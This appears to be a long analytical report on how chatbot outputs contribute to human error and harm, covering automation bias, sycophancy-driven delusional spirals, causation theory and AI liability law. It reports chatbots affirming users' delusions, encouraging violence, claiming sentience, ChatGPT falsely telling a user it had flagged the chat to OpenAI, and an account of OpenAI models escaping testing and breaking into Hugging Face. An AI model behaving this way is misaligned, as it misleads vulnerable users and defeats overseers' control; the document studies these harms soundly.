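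Training and warnings have had limited effects. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study had completed 20 hours of training and still followed flawed recommendations, but the study had no untrained group, so it is unclear whether the training helped. Researchers at Boston University warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex maths. According to Scientific American, the students then checked its summaries more often, but the warning had no significant effect on how often they checked its maths. Some said they already trusted AI with maths, and others said they had run out of time.

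A warning about a specific answer may do more to reduce over-trust. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi and colleagues, 2026), 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light based on the judgements of three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, though the plausible range for the difference is 1.4 to 13.9 points.

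The traffic light worked because other models could spot errors that the researchers had planted. Models may be worse at catching errors they would make themselves, and a green light on a shared mistake would give a doctor one more reason not to check. The traffic light also assesses only the recommendation, so, like the two rates, it doesn't capture what the reader takes the recommendation to mean.

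Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports a study of doctors and laypeople in which AI explanations did more harm than good in some situations. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations reduce over-trust when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. For example, a lawyer can easily check a cited judgment by opening a link to it, but not by reading three fluent paragraphs about why it is relevant.

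Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 participants, produced the most encouraging result. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They followed wrong advice 57.7% of the time, compared with 80.0% for people who had neither these rewards nor feedback. They also rejected correct advice less often (7.8% compared with 12.4%), so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. But an experimenter can reveal a puzzle's answer within seconds, while someone who acts on a misread endorsement may not learn of the mistake until it has done harm.

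### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to remain aware of what the Act calls automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output, particularly when it provides information or recommendations for human decisions. They must also be able to disregard or override the output.

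AI Frontiers criticises Article 14 for requiring human oversight without examining how AI changes the overseer's judgement. That is a little unfair, because the article mentions automation bias by name, but requiring overseers to be aware of the bias is a weak demand. Awareness was not enough for the physicians in Pakistan, who had studied the limits of AI for 20 hours, or for the Louisiana lawyer, who knew that the first draft contained fabrications. Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately verified it.

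As passed in 2024, the Act applies these duties to systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit scoring from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The original dates may no longer apply, so companies can find their deadline in the Act's current text. Under either timetable, Article 14 would cover a hospital's diagnostic system but usually not a general chatbot that someone asks about replacing salt in their diet.

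## How a false belief grows over a long conversation

Misreading, sycophancy and over-trust can each do harm in a single exchange. In a long conversation they can also reinforce one another, as the user and chatbot build on each other's statements until the user firmly holds a false belief. Researchers call this a delusional spiral. People often call severe cases "AI psychosis", which is not a medical diagnosis.

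### The loop, turn by turn

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her phone gets warm after meetings with her manager, and asks whether her employer could be monitoring it. The chatbot correctly answers that some employers install monitoring software, which can drain a battery. She takes this as a sign that she is right. She then reports that the battery ran down on Thursday after another meeting, and asks whether that fits. The chatbot says, again correctly, that it does. She asks for a timeline, and the chatbot puts her dates, her guesses and its own earlier remarks into one tidy list. By the tenth turn she takes the surveillance for granted and asks who ordered it.

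Like the woman with the well, she has treated the chatbot's elaborations of her own account as new evidence. After nine turns about surveillance, the chatbot is also most likely to write more about surveillance, because it continues the text of the conversation, which now includes its own replies. If the chatbot has a memory feature, the same material can carry over into new conversations.

A user tells a chatbot she suspects her employer is spying on her, and none of its early replies endorses anything. If she confronts her manager after the third turn because she read those replies as validation, the chatbot's involvement is pseudo-active. By the fiftieth turn, the chatbot may be stating the spying as fact and agreeing that she should act. She is no longer misreading it at that point, which is why the definition fits many such conversations less well as they go on.

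*Who's in Charge?*, a study by Anthropic researchers, found a similar pattern in real conversations with Claude. It analysed summaries of 7,200 conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In most of them, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. It most often came from Claude agreeing with what the user already believed, and rarely from outright invention. Users seldom checked the belief against anything else.

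### A model of a perfectly rational user

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tests whether careful thinking protects people from this, using a simulated user who always updates by Bayes' rule. The user wants to know which of two claims is true, for example that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous. Each round of conversation has four steps.

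1. The user states an opinion. A user who is 70% sure of a claim states it 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot draws two facts that bear on the question. Each fact has a 3 in 5 chance of favouring the true claim and a 2 in 5 chance of favouring the false one.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. When it is impartial, it picks at random and reports truthfully. When it is sycophantic, it reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion the user has just stated, and invents it if necessary.
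4. The user updates their belief, and the next round begins.

The user starts out 50% sure of a false claim and talks with the chatbot for 100 rounds. Chandra and colleagues varied the share of rounds in which the chatbot was sycophantic and ran 10,000 simulated conversations at each setting. They counted a conversation as a spiral if the user became at least 99% sure of the claim. They call this outcome "catastrophic" only in the sense that the user might then do something dangerous, such as cancel a vaccination appointment.

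A user who thinks the chatbot is impartial multiplies the odds of a claim by 1.5 (3/5 divided by 2/5) after each report that supports it. Starting from even odds, they need 12 more reports for the false claim than for the true one to become 99% confident in it, since 99% confidence requires odds of 99 to 1 and 1.5 to the twelfth power is about 130. With an impartial chatbot, users reach that confidence in fewer than 1% of conversations. With a sycophantic one, chance events in the first few rounds matter far more, because a user who has drifted slightly towards the false claim states it more often, gets more support for it and drifts further. When every answer is sycophantic, half of the users end up sure of the false claim.

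Stopping the chatbot from inventing facts only partly helps. If each fact has a 40% chance of favouring the false claim, at least one of two facts will favour it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). When a user states the false claim, a truthful chatbot that always picks the most agreeable fact can therefore support it in 64% of rounds, compared with 40% for an impartial chatbot. Most of the facts the user sees then favour the false claim, even though they are all true. This comes close to pseudo-active involvement, because the chatbot never says that the false claim is right.

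Chandra and colleagues also simulated a warned user, who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to estimate from its answers how often it is. The table compares each combination with the baseline, the rate of spirals with an impartial chatbot.

| | User assumes the chatbot is impartial | User knows it may be sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot may invent facts | Above baseline from 10% sycophancy, rising to half of all conversations | Much rarer, but above baseline from 10% to 50% sycophancy |
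| Chatbot reports only true facts | Fewer spirals, but above baseline from 10% sycophancy | Rare, but above baseline from 20% sycophancy |

Warned users easily notice when a chatbot invents support for everything they say, so spirals become less common once sycophancy passes about 60%. It is harder to notice when a chatbot selects only true facts that support the user's view, and among warned users, this kind of chatbot caused more spirals than the kind that made things up.

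The paper's title is accurate, but the paper's large effects depend on a user who reasons perfectly from the false assumption that the chatbot is impartial. A rational user who has been warned and understands how the chatbot works should be wrong about once in every hundred times they are 99% sure. If the user starts from even odds, this limits spirals to about 1% of conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy the user thought possible. Chandra and colleagues reply to this kind of point that small rates matter at scale, since 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

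They also argue that if an ideal reasoner is vulnerable, ordinary people must be too. That holds only for people who get all their evidence from the chatbot. The simulated user has no friends, newspapers or other sources and cannot get bored and leave, so a real person who reasons less well may still do better. Other omissions cause the model to underestimate the risk. Real users may start out attached to a belief, dismiss evidence against it or lose sleep over it. The simulated chatbot also responds only to the user's latest opinion, so the model leaves out the influence of a long chat history.

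### Allan Brooks

Allan Brooks, a recruiter from Ontario, had used ChatGPT for years as little more than a search engine, according to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) dates the start of Brooks's delusional spiral to 6 May 2025. Over the next three weeks, he spent about 300 hours talking to the chatbot. He had no history of mental illness.

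Brooks and the chatbot, which he named Lawrence, discussed "chronoarithmics", their name for a supposed mathematical framework in which numbers interact with time. Hill and Freedman's *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (2025) describes how Brooks came to believe that the theory could break encryption and make levitation possible. His health, work and family life suffered, and he became convinced that he was under surveillance.

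Brooks took his doubts to ChatGPT more than 50 times. In one exchange that Futurism quotes, he asked whether he sounded crazy or delusional, and the reply began, "Not even remotely crazy." Transcripts in CTV News' *Ontario man alleges ChatGPT caused delusions, sues parent company OpenAI* include the lines "you are not crazy, you are ahead" and "the implications are real and urgent". All these reassurances came from one model, so together they were little more evidence than a single one, and each became part of the text the model used to generate the next.

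ChatGPT also repeatedly told Brooks, falsely, that it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI, according to an analysis of the log by former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler (Nolan, 2025, in Fortune's Chinese edition). A user who believes the company knows about the conversation might reasonably expect somebody to step in if anything were wrong.

Brooks believed that he and ChatGPT had discovered a weakness that threatened computer security everywhere, so he contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the US National Security Agency and Canada's cyber security authorities. He told Michigan Public (2026) that he became a "mad scientist phoning people like in the movies". Nobody responded, and he began to doubt the discovery. He took the claims to Google's Gemini, which eventually replied that they were impossible. When he confronted ChatGPT, it replied that none of it was real.

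Gemini's answer could be explained by its being a different model or by the lack of a three-week conversation about chronoarithmics behind it. If the reason was the lack of history, a new ChatGPT conversation with memory switched off might have worked as well. The authorities' silence probably helped too, because it was evidence that did not come from a chatbot, but he got that evidence only by acting on the belief.

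Brooks's case shows how a spiral can lead someone to act, but it is a poor example of pseudo-active involvement. Brooks, who is now suing OpenAI, told KION that the chatbot "basically said, you need to immediately warn everyone". If that is right, ChatGPT's involvement was active, because it told him to act. He also understood its reassurances correctly but trusted them too much.

### What patients' logs contain

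The most informative clinical case comes from Pierre and colleagues, because they had both their patient's medical history and her chat logs. She was a 26-year-old medical professional who understood how language models work. After what she called a 36-hour sleep deficit while on call, she began using GPT-4o, partly to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself.

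ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace her brother and that a "full consciousness download" was not possible. But it also produced a long list of his traces online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As her conviction grew, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Several hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated and believing that she could communicate with him.

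She also had depression, anxiety, a prescription for stimulants and, by her own account, a long-standing tendency towards magical thinking. Three months later, after her psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulants, she lost sleep while travelling and the delusions returned. By then ChatGPT had moved to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and the new delusions arose largely without its encouragement. The relapse suggests that she could become psychotic without a chatbot's encouragement, but it doesn't establish that she would have become ill the first time without it. A neuropsychiatrist not involved in the case told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the only cause.

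The largest collection of logs comes from a Stanford University study, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). It covers 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. An AI model labelled every message, and in a sample its labels matched the majority view of human readers 78% of the time. The model identified delusional thinking in 15.5% of users' messages. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2%.

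Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. Affectionate replies may have kept people talking, or people who were already attached may simply have talked more.

These logs cannot show how common spirals are, because the researchers recruited people who reported harm and left out logs without signs of delusion. But the logs record what the chatbots wrote, which medical notes rarely do. They also make it hard to argue that the chatbots were only the subject of these people's delusions, as a television or radio might be.

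### How many people are affected

Larger studies cover more people in much less detail. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched the records of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee (*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, 2026). Researchers in Denmark searched the records of a regional psychiatric service, as described in Aarhus University's *New research*. Anthropic examined its own chatbot in the study of Claude, and OpenAI did the same in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

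| Source | Out of | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergson and colleagues | 215,712 mental health patients | Psychosis that chatbot use had worsened | 28 (0.013%) |
| Danish records | 53,974 psychiatric patients | Possible harm of any kind from chatbots | 38 (0.07%), of whom 11 had delusions (0.02%) |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT users active in a given week | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
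| *Who's in Charge?* | 1.5 million Claude conversations | Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief or acted on it | 0.048% |

These similar-looking percentages have different denominators. One person can have hundreds of conversations, and psychiatric patients are much more likely than the public to have delusions, so none of the figures measures the risk to an ordinary user.

OpenAI's figure is the easiest to misuse. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculates that 0.07% of roughly 800 million weekly users is about 560,000 people. That figure covers people who may be ill for any reason, including those whose illness began years before ChatGPT existed. OpenAI also points out that when a condition is very rare, even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

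The hospital figures are probably too low, since they depend on a doctor learning about the chatbot use and writing it down. Nobody systematically asked the Danish patients about chatbots, and the search of their records covered only "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and their misspellings. In the same records, 32 patients used chatbots in ways that seemed good for their mental health, such as talking through problems or easing loneliness.

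In Anthropic's study, an AI model classified the conversations, and the researchers did not read them. The researchers consider 0.048% a likely minimum because users often don't come back to describe what happened. Misclassification could make the estimate too high or too low.

### Do chatbots start delusions?

A sceptic can accept these numbers and still doubt that chatbots make anyone ill. People had delusions about technology long before computers. In 1919, psychiatrists described patients who believed an "influencing machine" was controlling them. If hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, some will become psychotic while using one, and their delusions will naturally be about it.

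Chandra and colleagues note that the Human Line Project, a support group, had documented almost 300 cases. Such cases and press reports are a biased sample, because people join the group when they believe a chatbot harmed them, and journalists choose the most striking stories. In 2025 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander tried to reduce this bias by asking his readers about people they knew. He estimated that AI psychosis affects about 1 person in 10,000 a year on a loose definition and about 1 in 100,000 on a strict one. The estimate is rough, since his readers are not typical of the public and were judging friends and relatives from a distance, but it suggests that the problem is rare, especially among people with no earlier sign of illness.

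The Vanderbilt records support part of the sceptical case. Bergson and colleagues judged that chatbots had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 patients and had brought on new symptoms in only three who were previously healthy. Twenty-five had taken psychiatric medication before. A June 2026 case report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, likewise treats the chatbot as one of several influences, not the main cause.

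However, 17 of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 patients with psychotic disorders whose chatbot use was harmless. Chatbots may be especially dangerous to people in the early stages of an illness. Alternatively, the illness may lead to the conversations, if people turn to a chatbot to explain thoughts that have begun to frighten them. Medical notes can't show which explanation is right, because they don't record how the illness would have developed without the chatbot. For the same reason, *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, concludes that the evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

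The review is right about psychosis as an illness, but the logs are good evidence for a narrower claim, that chatbots have repeatedly affirmed and elaborated particular delusions. That could matter even if no chatbot has ever made a healthy person psychotic, because someone who would have had a vague suspicion anyway may leave the conversation with named culprits, a timeline and a plan.

### Testing models on the same user

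In simulated conversations, every model faces the same user, so differences between users can't explain differences in the replies. For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 messages from a stressed, isolated man who gradually slips into psychosis and sent one a day to 15 models in late 2025. Four trained psychology students rated the replies.

By day 3, Claude Haiku 4.5 was describing the man's experiences in clinical terms and advising him to step away from the chatbot. The researchers consider this premature, since his symptoms were still mild. GPT-5.1 Instant recognised the problem on day 7 and described it consistently from day 21, but never suggested that he take a break from the chatbot. GPT-4o did not recognise the problem until day 22. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro engaged with his ideas for all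 30 days without recognising that he was ill.

The man got worse on a set schedule regardless of the model's replies, so we cannot tell from the test whether a better reply would have helped him. Each model also had only one conversation. According to *Lost in Delusion* (2026), no earlier work had separated delusional statements from distress in matched conversations of several turns. A model that seems to recognise a delusion may be reacting to the user's obvious distress, and might miss a delusion in a cheerful user with a grand theory.

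Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *DelusionEval* by using real conversations, with 589 excerpts from the logs of 18 people in the Stanford collection. They gave newer models each conversation up to one of the user's messages and scored the next reply. For the following turn, they returned to the original transcript, so a model's own replies never affected what came later.

The researchers counted a reply as delusional if, for example, it endorsed a delusion or claimed that the chatbot was sentient. The original replies were delusional 86.2% of the time and GPT-5.4's only 15.6%, but this exaggerates the improvement because the researchers had picked excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly. When they ran GPT-4o again on the same excerpts, its rate was 50.3%, which is a fairer baseline. GPT-5.4 still did clearly better than that, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate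 was higher, at 64.1%. Newer models have since replaced all three.

The test also supports the idea that earlier messages influence a chatbot's next answer. When the researchers placed 350 earlier messages before an excerpt, the rate at which chatbots failed to discourage self-harm in users with suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. An extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points, even after accounting for how delusional the chatbot's earlier replies were. Developers who test a model only on short conversations will therefore underestimate the problem.

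### From belief to action

A false belief may harm only the person who holds it, or nobody. Pseudo-active involvement requires the person to act on the belief, and there is much less evidence about such acts than about the beliefs themselves.

In the Stanford logs, 2 of the 19 users felt a need to tell authorities such as the media, security services or scientific institutions about their discoveries. Users expressed violent thoughts about other people in 82 messages. Chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7% of those cases. They encouraged it in a third of cases according to the paper's introduction and one of its charts, but in 17% according to its main text. These figures don't show whether users went on to act violently. One participant died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. That user had also talked of killing OpenAI employees, believing that the company was committing genocide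 against sentient AIs.

Anthropic's study gives the broadest view of how people act on false beliefs. One summary covers about 50 instances in which users came to believe in conspiracies or other distorted accounts of reality, such as that intelligence agencies were watching them or that people who had died were actually alive and stalking them. Some cancelled subscriptions, sent confrontational messages, ended relationships or prepared public announcements. They lost money, damaged relationships and ran into legal trouble. Most still held the belief when the conversation ended, so they had no reason to report a mistake. Many of them probably hadn't misread Claude, since the study describes it confirming such beliefs with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN".

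These sources omit people who believed something just as firmly and did nothing. Without them, nobody can calculate how likely a believer is to act, or whether a chatbot's agreement changes that likelihood. Chandra and colleagues assume a threshold of 99%, but real people might act on a much weaker belief if the danger seemed urgent, or never act on a stronger one. The lawsuits over Jonathan Gavalas and Stein-Erik Soelberg concern people who did act. To compare them with people who didn't, researchers would have to follow people with similar beliefs over time, using their chat logs and some record of their behaviour outside the conversation.

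## Is the AI a cause of the harm or an input to human error?

Even a complete record of what a user read and did would not settle whether the chatbot caused the harm. A company can accept the whole record and still argue that its product only supplied words, while a person decided what to do with them. That argument is partly right, but breaking it into steps makes its weak points easier to see.

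### The argument that the AI is only an input

1. The output did not call for the act.
2. The person chose the act freely.
3. A free and informed choice breaks the causal chain between whatever came before it and the harm.
4. Therefore, the person alone caused the harm.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if every premise is true. The second premise describes the choice as free, but the third applies only to choices that are both free and informed. In pseudo-active involvement, the person is always mistaken about something, at least about what the output endorsed.

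In an invented case that helps test the premises, Nora runs a summer camp for children. The mains water fails one evening, and she asks a chatbot whether boiling pond water kills the germs in it. It correctly replies that a minute at a rolling boil kills bacteria, viruses and parasites. She takes this to mean the boiled water is safe to drink, and serves it. But the pond has a bloom of blue-green algae, which can produce toxins that boiling doesn't remove, and twenty children fall ill.

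The first premise is true here, since the chatbot answered a question about germs and never suggested serving the water. But an output can cause an act without recommending it. A fuel gauge stuck on "full" can leave a driver stranded in the desert, even though it gives no instruction to drive there. The premise shows that the chatbot did not incite Nora, but it doesn't settle whether its answer was a cause.

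### Two tests for a cause

The usual first test of whether something caused a harm is whether the harm would have happened without it. If, without the chatbot's answer, Nora would have driven to a shop for bottled water, then the answer was a cause by this test.

Suppose a camping handbook on her desk contained the same sentence about boiling, and she would have read it if the chatbot had been unavailable. The children would have fallen ill anyway, so the chatbot's answer fails the test. The handbook would also have failed if she had used it, because she could have asked the chatbot instead. The test therefore implies that neither source could have caused her belief, which can't be right because she got it from one of them.

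Under a better test for such cases, from legal theory, something is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together are sufficient for the result. The chatbot's answer, Nora's reading of it, the thirsty children and the dry taps were together enough to make her serve the water. Without the answer, the rest would not have been enough. The unopened handbook played no part, so it doesn't change this. Her decision and the toxic bloom were then enough to make the children ill, so the answer was a cause of the illness.

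This test has two limits. The pond, the kettle and the broken water main also count as causes under it, so passing it doesn't distinguish the chatbot from them. The test also assumes that some set of conditions can be sufficient for a human decision, although another camp leader might have read the same answer and bought bottled water. That assumption is reasonable for a routine choice like Nora's, but much less reasonable for a man deciding whether to attack his neighbour.

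The handbook also matters less if we compare the chatbot's answer with a better one. In a negligence claim, a court compares what the developer did with what a careful developer would have done. Suppose a careful developer's chatbot would have added that boiling does not remove algal toxins. Nora would then have bought bottled water and never opened the handbook, so the omission passes even the but-for test. The developer can point to other sources to defend having answered the question, but this is a poor defence for leaving out the warning.

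### Free choices and informed choices

The second premise holds for Nora, who was in a hurry but wasn't forced to act. It is doubtful for a child or someone in a psychotic episode. Researchers don't know whether chatbots start delusions, but a delusional person's choice is less free whatever caused the illness.

The third premise comes from *Causation in the Law* (1959), in which the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that a later human act breaks the causal chain if it is free, deliberate and informed, and is intended to cause the harm. Lawyers call this an intervening act.

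Suppose Nora had known about the toxins and served the water to make the children ill. On Hart and Honoré's account, her act would break the causal chain, and the chatbot's answer would be mere background. If she had known that some algae are toxic and taken a chance, the break would be weaker, because she would have accepted a risk without intending the harm. In the original story, she knew nothing about the toxins and thought the water was safe, so her decision to serve it is a weak break.

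The chatbot did not create her ignorance, since she knew nothing about algae before she asked, and this distinguishes her from a user who was told something false. But she was unsure and looking for information before the chatbot answered, and she stopped looking afterwards.

Someone who takes a chatbot's sympathy as approval of a killing still knows that the victim will die. They are wrong about the approval but intend the harm, so the causal break between the AI's output and the death is strong. A person who kills because they wrongly believe the victim is about to attack them is an intermediate case, since they intend the death but are wrong about the reason for it. The argument that the AI is only an input is therefore strongest for violent crimes, which attract most of the attention, and weakest for accidents like Nora's.

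Courts sometimes reject the third premise even when the later choice is fully informed. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), an English court held a decorator liable for a theft because he had left a client's house unlocked. The thief acted freely and knowingly, but the reason for locking the door was to keep thieves out. A chatbot developer could be in a similar position if it knows that users often misread a certain kind of answer and has a duty to guard against the misreading.

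*Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, a 2026 paper on the law of war by Saito, Godsoe and Phan, seems to support the premise. It examines when civilians who launch cyberattacks using AI lose their legal protection from attack. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, which under guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross usually means that their act causes the harm in one step. The paper expressly excludes cases in which an AI persuades or misleads a civilian into causing harm, on the grounds that the human remains the proximate cause, meaning the one close enough to the harm to count in law, and that the harder questions are about the person's intent.

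This support is weaker than it appears. The rule identifies which civilians are taking part in the fighting, so concluding under it that a person directly caused a harm doesn't imply that nothing else did. It also differs from the but-for test. As Saito and colleagues explain, paying for weapons may be indispensable to an attack without directly causing it, while a lookout at an ambush takes a direct part even if the attackers could have managed without one.

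The word "alone" in the argument's conclusion is also hard to justify when the choice was uninformed. A harm can have several causes, and identifying one doesn't rule out the others. In most cases of pseudo-active involvement, both the AI's output and the human error are causes of the harm. The main exception is when the person knowingly set out to do harm.

### Cause, responsibility and blame

Calling the chatbot a cause of the harm doesn't by itself excuse the user, though people often resist the word because it sounds like an excuse. Cause, responsibility and blame are separate questions. A cause is something that contributed to the harm. Whoever is responsible has to answer for it, for instance by paying compensation, and the law sometimes requires this of people who did nothing wrong. People are to blame only if they could and should have acted differently.

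| | A cause? | Responsible? | To blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | Yes | Yes, because the children were in her care | Partly, because she could have phoned the water company |
| The chatbot | Yes, through its answer | No, because it cannot pay or answer to a court | No, on the usual view that blame requires a moral agent |
| The developer | Yes, through the chatbot's design | Depends on the law | Depends on whether it knew about such misreadings and could have prevented them cheaply |

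Nora's share of the blame does not reduce the developer's. If the developer had seen hundreds of similar misreadings and ignored them, it would be seriously at fault even if Nora had been careless too.

### Harm that appears only in the totals

A design can cause many harms even though nobody can show that it caused any particular one. Suppose 10 million people a year ask a chatbot how to make pond or stream water safe. If its answers include the line about algae, 100 of these conversations lead to a poisoning, compared with 130 if the answers leave it out. Leaving it out therefore causes 30 extra poisonings a year.

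For each of the 130 victims, the chance that their poisoning was one of the 30 extra ones is about 23%. A civil court usually requires a claimant to show that the defendant's fault more likely than not caused the harm, so if these statistics are the only evidence, all 130 claims fail.

Epidemiologists use a general formula for this:

share of cases due to the design = (relative risk − 1) / relative risk

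The relative risk is the rate of harm with the design divided by the rate without it, here 1.3. The share passes 50% only when the relative risk is above 2, so a design could increase poisonings by 90% and no victim could prove a case from the numbers alone. A chat log can help, for example if Nora wrote that she was about to buy bottled water and then changed her mind after the answer.

The formula can also underestimate the share. For example, the shorter answer might prevent 20 poisonings because it is easier to follow, but cause 50 others. The total would still rise by 30, but the design would be responsible for 50 of the 130 cases, or 38%. The totals would be the same if the design had caused 30 poisonings and prevented none, so we can't tell from them which happened.

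Measuring such an effect directly would take an enormous experiment. With 10 million people seeing each version, a difference between 100 and 130 poisonings would be barely distinguishable from chance. Measuring the misreading itself is much easier. If 10% of readers wrongly conclude from one version that the pond is safe, and 13% do so from the other, a study with about 1,800 readers per version would probably detect the difference. Researchers would then have to assume that more misreadings lead to more poisonings, which is plausible but not certain.

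The result also depends on what the chatbot is compared with. If people without a chatbot would have poisoned others 200 times, both versions prevent poisonings, but the version without the warning still causes 30 more than the one with it. A company's claim that its product reduces harm overall can therefore be true even when its critics are right that a design choice is making people ill.

### What California and New York count as catastrophic

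California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and report catastrophic risks. The text that California enacted in September 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material one that a model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

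- provides expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

"Materially contribute" is a causal standard broad enough to allow several causes, including a human one. But the three kinds of conduct exclude almost all pseudo-active involvement. If Nora's pond water had seriously injured 60 children, the incident would not count, because the chatbot did none of the three. The single-incident rule also excludes the 30 extra poisonings, however many years they continued.

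The definition excludes risks from information publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. This resembles the handbook argument but is more generous to developers, because the other source only has to exist, and nobody has to show that the person would have found it. The exclusion fits the fact about boiling better than it fits a chatbot's agreement with a user's private plan, which no handbook contains. Another exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government, so many misreadings by federal officials would also fall outside it.

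This doesn't mean that legislators thought misreadings were harmless. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee describes SB 53 as "very light-touch" and focused on transparency, and a law about what companies must disclose doesn't settle who pays for an injury. The law may also change. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, asked the state in August 2026 to toughen it. The request followed an incident in which the AI itself acted, when OpenAI's own models escaped testing and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

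New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally limited when harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor" counted as the developer's. Under the version in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), such harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and a different design, security measure or safety protocol could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

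Nora's case shows how much depends on the second condition. The chatbot's answer was arguably a substantial factor, and one extra line would have prevented the harm. But in the invented figures, only about one in 77,000 of these conversations is followed by a poisoning, so a poisoning is hardly a "probable consequence" of any one of them. Across 10 million conversations, some poisonings are practically certain. The clause did not specify whether a court should consider the single conversation or all 10 million.

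No court is likely to resolve this, because the clause no longer exists. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The current text in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) has no rule about intervening actors and defines catastrophic risk in nearly the same words as California. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* keeps part of the old idea by preserving a developer's right to argue that another person, entity or factor may be responsible for the harm, but it does not specify whether a court should accept that argument. Injured people cannot sue under the Act, so they have to rely on older law.

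### What the courts have decided

No court appears to have ruled yet on whether a chatbot's output caused a user's act. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that causation will be the deciding issue in negligence and wrongful-death claims, and that outcomes will depend heavily on the facts of each case. It is also unclear whether courts will treat language models as products. If they do, a claimant could rely on strict liability, under which a maker can be liable for a defect even if it was not careless.

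The most relevant ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued over the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had spent months talking to role-playing chatbots on the Character.AI app. In their last exchange, he asked one of them what it would think if he could come home right now, and it replied, "please do my sweet king". A stranger would read this as an affectionate line in a story. If "home" meant death to him and nothing earlier in the conversation had made this clear, he may have read permission into a reply that did not give it. If he had made it clear, the reply was much closer to encouragement.

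In May 2025 the court allowed most of the case to proceed. Garcia had alleged that the chatbots' humanlike design was a defect, and the court provisionally accepted that this defect had led Sewell to ascribe "too much meaning" to their text. It therefore treated his misreading as a result of the design, whereas someone who sees the AI as only an input to human error would say the misreading broke the chain of causation. The court also noted allegations that Google employees had warned about users reading too much into such text. A developer that expects users to misread its chatbot will find it harder to argue that a misreading was an independent event.

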